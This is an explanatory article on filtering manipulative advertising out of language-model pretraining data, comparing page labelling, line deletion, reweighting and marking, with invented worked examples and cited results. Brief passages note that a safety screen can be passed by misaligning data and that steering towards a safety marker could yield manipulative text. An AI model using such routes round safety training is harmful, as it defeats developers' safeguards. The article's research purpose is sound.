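The propella-1 labels are specific enough to write a rule with. For example, a developer could drop a page if either of these is true:

- its commercial bias is "heavy" and its content type is instructional, analytical, a news report or a review;
- its commercial bias is "heavy" or "pure marketing" and its writing quality is "poor" or "unacceptable".

The first condition targets marketing disguised as information, and the second targets crude spam. An ordinary shop page should pass the filter if it is decently written, because its content type would be "transactional". The table shows what the rule would probably do to the tea texts, based on the label definitions.

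| Text | Likely labels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword spam | Pure marketing, unacceptable quality | Dropped |
| High-pressure sales page | Pure marketing, transactional, decent quality | Kept |
| Honest product description | Moderate bias or higher, transactional | Kept |
| Night-shift worker's story | Heavy bias if the model notices the pitch, minimal if not | Uncertain |
| Advertorial with the invented trial | No or minimal bias, instructional | Kept |

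The last advertorial stays in the data because it names no brand and makes no offer, and the sales page stays because the rule exempts open selling. Dropping every "pure marketing" page would remove the sales page, but also honest brochures.

The computing cost is modest. On one H100 chip, the largest propella-1 model labels a million pages in about 10.3 hours, so a billion pages would take about 10,300 hours and cost about $26,000 at an assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour. Labelling all 38.7 billion web documents that passed Olmo 3's rules would take around 400,000 hours and cost about $1 million. The smallest propella-1 model would cut the time by only about a third. Labelling a sample and training a small classifier on it, as FineWeb-Edu's developers did, would probably be cheaper.

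Labels already exist for some corpora. OpenEuroLLM, a European project, hosts Idahl and colleagues' labels on a page that now lists 5.89 billion rows. A developer who uses one of those corpora only has to match the labels to the documents.

It's less clear what the filtering would achieve. Idahl and colleagues did not test whether it improves models, and called that test the most important next step. No such test seems to have appeared since.

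### How many honest pages would a detector discard?

Even a fairly accurate detector can discard more honest pages than manipulative ones, because honest pages are much more common. The table uses invented error rates and an invented corpus of a million pages, 2% of them manipulative.

| Kind of page | Before | Share flagged | Discarded | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious manipulation | 15,000 | 90% | 13,500 | 1,500 |
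| Disguised manipulation | 5,000 | 50% | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Honest promotion | 100,000 | 30% | 30,000 | 70,000 |
| Everything else | 880,000 | 1% | 8,800 | 871,200 |
| All pages | 1,000,000 | 5.5% | 54,800 | 945,200 |

The detector catches 80% of the manipulative pages, but 71% of the pages it discards are honest, or about 2.4 for every manipulative one. If manipulation were ten times rarer and the error rates stayed the same, it would discard about 24 honest pages for every manipulative one.

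Many developers could accept this loss, since only 4% of the honest pages disappear and ordinary rule-based filters often remove far more. The bigger problem is that the losses fall mainly on honest promotion, which includes examples of how to sell something without tricks. The filter removes 30% of it. Disguised manipulation also grows from 25% to 62.5% of all manipulation, although its share of the whole corpus falls by about half.

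Real error rates for detecting manipulation are hard to find. In *Persuasion Index*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a related task, predicting which texts persuade people. They scored each text on 55 features, such as statistics, appeals to authority and urgent wording, and compared a simple model built on those scores with GPT-4o. The simple model picked the argument that people found more convincing in 77.5% of pairs, and GPT-4o did so in 85.5%.

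Both did much worse at predicting whether an argument had shifted its readers' views. GPT-4o caught 98% of the arguments that had, but it did so by calling nearly every argument persuasive, and only 33% of those it flagged were. The simple model caught 54%, and 36% of those it flagged were persuasive. A persuasive argument can be honest, so these figures are not error rates for manipulation, but they suggest that the rates in the table may be too optimistic.

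Individual techniques are easier to detect. Gong and colleagues showed people pairs of texts, one that their software had scored high for a technique and one that it had scored low, without revealing the scores. People's rankings matched the software's in 86.2% of 289 comparisons. A developer could use the software to find pages that press readers with deadlines and shortages. But it doesn't check facts, so it would count the advertorial's invented trial as evidence. Gong and colleagues also tested it only on English arguments, not on sales copy.

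Balcells Obeso and colleagues found in October 2026 that data can pass a safety screen and still misalign a model.

### Deleting only the promotional lines

Deleting individual lines wastes less text than dropping whole pages. In FinerWeb-10BT, Henriksson and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to label lines of text, trained a classifier on those labels, and used it to clean a 10-billion-token sample of FineWeb. They removed 8% of the data in one version and 25% in a stricter one. They then trained small GPT-2 models (124 million parameters) on the original sample and both cleaned versions, with five runs for each.

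Both cleaned versions reached the original's best score on HellaSwag about 6,000 steps sooner, which saved 32% of the training time, and their final scores were slightly higher. Those scores were only about 31%, where random guessing gives 25%, so the models had learned little of what the test measures. The stricter filter removed three times as much text as the other, but the two cleaned versions' final scores were almost the same.

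This result can't be credited to removing promotional text, because the researchers removed all eight kinds of bad line together and most of those lines were not promotional. They also did not compare this filtering with deleting the same amount of text at random, though they planned to add that comparison later. HellaSwag doesn't test for manipulation, so the experiment shows only that this kind of cleaning need not harm a small model's ability.

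In testing, the classifier wrongly rejected about 9% of clean lines. Since 86% of all lines were clean, that error rate would delete 7.8% of all lines by mistake, nearly as much as the looser filter removed in total. The researchers adjusted the scores before filtering, so the real loss was probably smaller, but they did not report the figure.

The published examples also show how a line filter can hide a page's purpose. A header identifying a page as a press release got one of the lowest scores, 0.0055, while a line praising the look of a shirt got one of the highest, 0.9655. The praise may well come from a real customer, but the same line would suit a fake testimonial. A filter that scored lines this way would remove the header that identifies a page as publicity but keep the praise on it.

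### Training less often on commercial registers

A developer can avoid judging individual pages by reducing the weight of a whole register. If a register makes up a share *s* of the corpus, and the developer samples its pages at a fraction *w* of the normal rate, then

new share = *ws* ÷ (*ws* + 1 − *s*)

If a register makes up 10.8% of the corpus, sampling it at a quarter of the normal rate would reduce its share to 2.9%. The training data would still include some shop pages, and a mislabelled page would have a one-in-four chance of being used.

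However, reweighting advertising treats honest and dishonest sellers alike. If a tenth of the register was manipulative before, about a tenth still is afterwards. Disguised promotion that the classifier takes for a blog or an encyclopaedia article keeps its full weight, so its share of the corpus rises slightly. Reweighting is therefore a reasonable way to reduce advertising but a poor way to make the remaining advertising less manipulative.

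### Keeping the text but marking it

Marking means labelling a suspect page so that the model learns from it and also learns that it belongs to a category to avoid. The idea became prominent in 2023, when Korbak and colleagues trained small models on text paired with scores for how well it matched human preferences. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports that this made the models less toxic than fine-tuning did.

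Maini and colleagues extended the idea to models with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and inserted a special marker at a random 5% of positions in the harmful ones. The marker never appeared in safe text. When the trained model writes, a search procedure considers several possible continuations at each step and estimates how likely the marker is to follow each one. It discards the half most likely to be followed by the marker, then chooses the most likely text from the rest.

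They combined marking with other changes to the training text, adding them one at a time. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after safety training followed by unrelated training on maths problems, which tends to weaken the effects of safety training.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
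| Safest pages and rewritten harmful ones | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education texts | 20.0% |
| The same, plus markers used to steer the output | 8.4% |

Simply removing harmful pages made the model worse. Maini and colleagues think this is because the model never learned to handle unsafe material. The safest pages may also have been less varied, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations. The timing of the marker also mattered, since models trained with it only during instruction tuning complied with about 30% of the requests.

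*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), a follow-up, found that starting these methods in the middle of pretraining gave the safest models under ordinary use, while starting them at the beginning worked best with the marker-based search.

Developers could apply the same approach to advertising by marking promotional pages or rewriting them with an explanation. When Maini and colleagues rewrote harmful pages, they added context about why the material was harmful. A rewritten tea advertorial could likewise begin by explaining that a seller wrote it and that the trial has no source. Nemotron-CC's Wikipedia-style rewriting, by contrast, would tend to remove signs of who wrote a page.

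Marking still needs a detector, but the detector's mistakes do less harm. In the earlier example, the model would still learn from the 30,000 honest promotional pages, including the facts in them. But it would also learn to link those pages with the marker, so steering away from the marker might make it worse at writing an honest product description. The search also slows down the model's writing, and anyone running their own copy of the model could steer towards the marker to get more manipulative text.

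### The case for keeping some bad text

A model that has never seen a sales trick may fail to recognise one. The best evidence for this kind of worry comes from research on toxic text. For *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The table compares models trained with and without 10% toxic text, using a score from 0 to 100 for how toxic their writing was on one set of prompts.

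| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful answers | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Instruction tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

"Steering" here means shifting the model's internal activity away from a direction that represents toxicity. Training on toxic text made the untreated model worse, but every treatment then worked better on that model than on the clean one. Li and colleagues found that toxicity was easier to identify in the internal activity of models that had seen more of it, which would explain why it was easier to suppress. However, the steered models became more toxic again when more than 10% of the training text was toxic, and strong steering made the models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

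Marking each training passage with a note saying whether it was toxic did nearly as well as weak steering in their comparison. A model trained on clean text with these notes scored 19.0 on the first set of prompts, but on a second set it scored 30.1, barely better than the untreated clean model's 31.2.

These results may not carry over to manipulation, which can be harder to recognise from its wording than abuse on 4chan. A good advertorial looks like an article. A model that reads a thousand unlabelled advertorials might learn only their claims, such as that chamomile cures insomnia. To learn what an advertorial is, it probably needs some that are labelled, or writing about the tricks, such as consumer advice and rulings against advertisers. Most filters would also leave plenty of examples in the data. The detector in the invented corpus, for instance, missed 4,000 manipulative pages out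 of every million.

Another argument applies to filtering in general. Mohri and colleagues compared a random 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl with five filtered versions. Small models did better on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters and enough training had the lowest prediction error on the unfiltered sample. For a full-sized corpus of 240 trillion tokens, they estimate that unfiltered text would become the better choice at about 10³⁰ computing operations, some 2,000 times as many as in the largest training runs they cite. They expect filtering to remain useful until then.

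They make an exception for false text that looks just like good text, which they expect to do harm however large the model is. The advertorial with the invented trial is an example. Mohri and colleagues argue that such text is rare, because web pages matching exam questions supported the correct answer at least ten times as often as they contradicted it. But those questions covered subjects such as astronomy and world religions, where few pages advertise products. Claims about sleep remedies could be much less reliable.

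### Who decides what counts as manipulation?

People ask chatbots to compare prices, explain warranties and write advertisements, and a model trained on little commercial text might do these jobs badly. This is a good reason for developers to filter out specific tricks or disguises instead of everything promotional, even though a narrower rule misses more manipulation.

Manipulation is harder to identify in political and religious writing. One reader may see a sermon about damnation as emotional blackmail and another as a sincere warning. A campaign leaflet may frighten people with a true statistic. A manipulation detector would apply one set of judgments to billions of pages, probably those of the language model that labelled its training examples. Existing quality filters also make contestable choices, and a published rule with named labels would at least be easier to inspect than a single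 quality score.

Developers can sometimes filter text by who wrote it, without judging its style or deciding whether it is manipulative. Waight and colleagues found scripted Chinese news by matching passages to known government scripts, and a filter could do the same wherever the original texts are available. This method would not help with a tea company that publishes under invented names.

Idahl and colleagues recommend a different filtering threshold for each language because commercial bias varies so much between them. Dropping every document with HPLT's persuasion label would remove 37% of the Czech collection, and Czech has far less text than English to begin with. Looser thresholds would keep more text in smaller languages, but their speakers would get models trained on a larger share of advertising.
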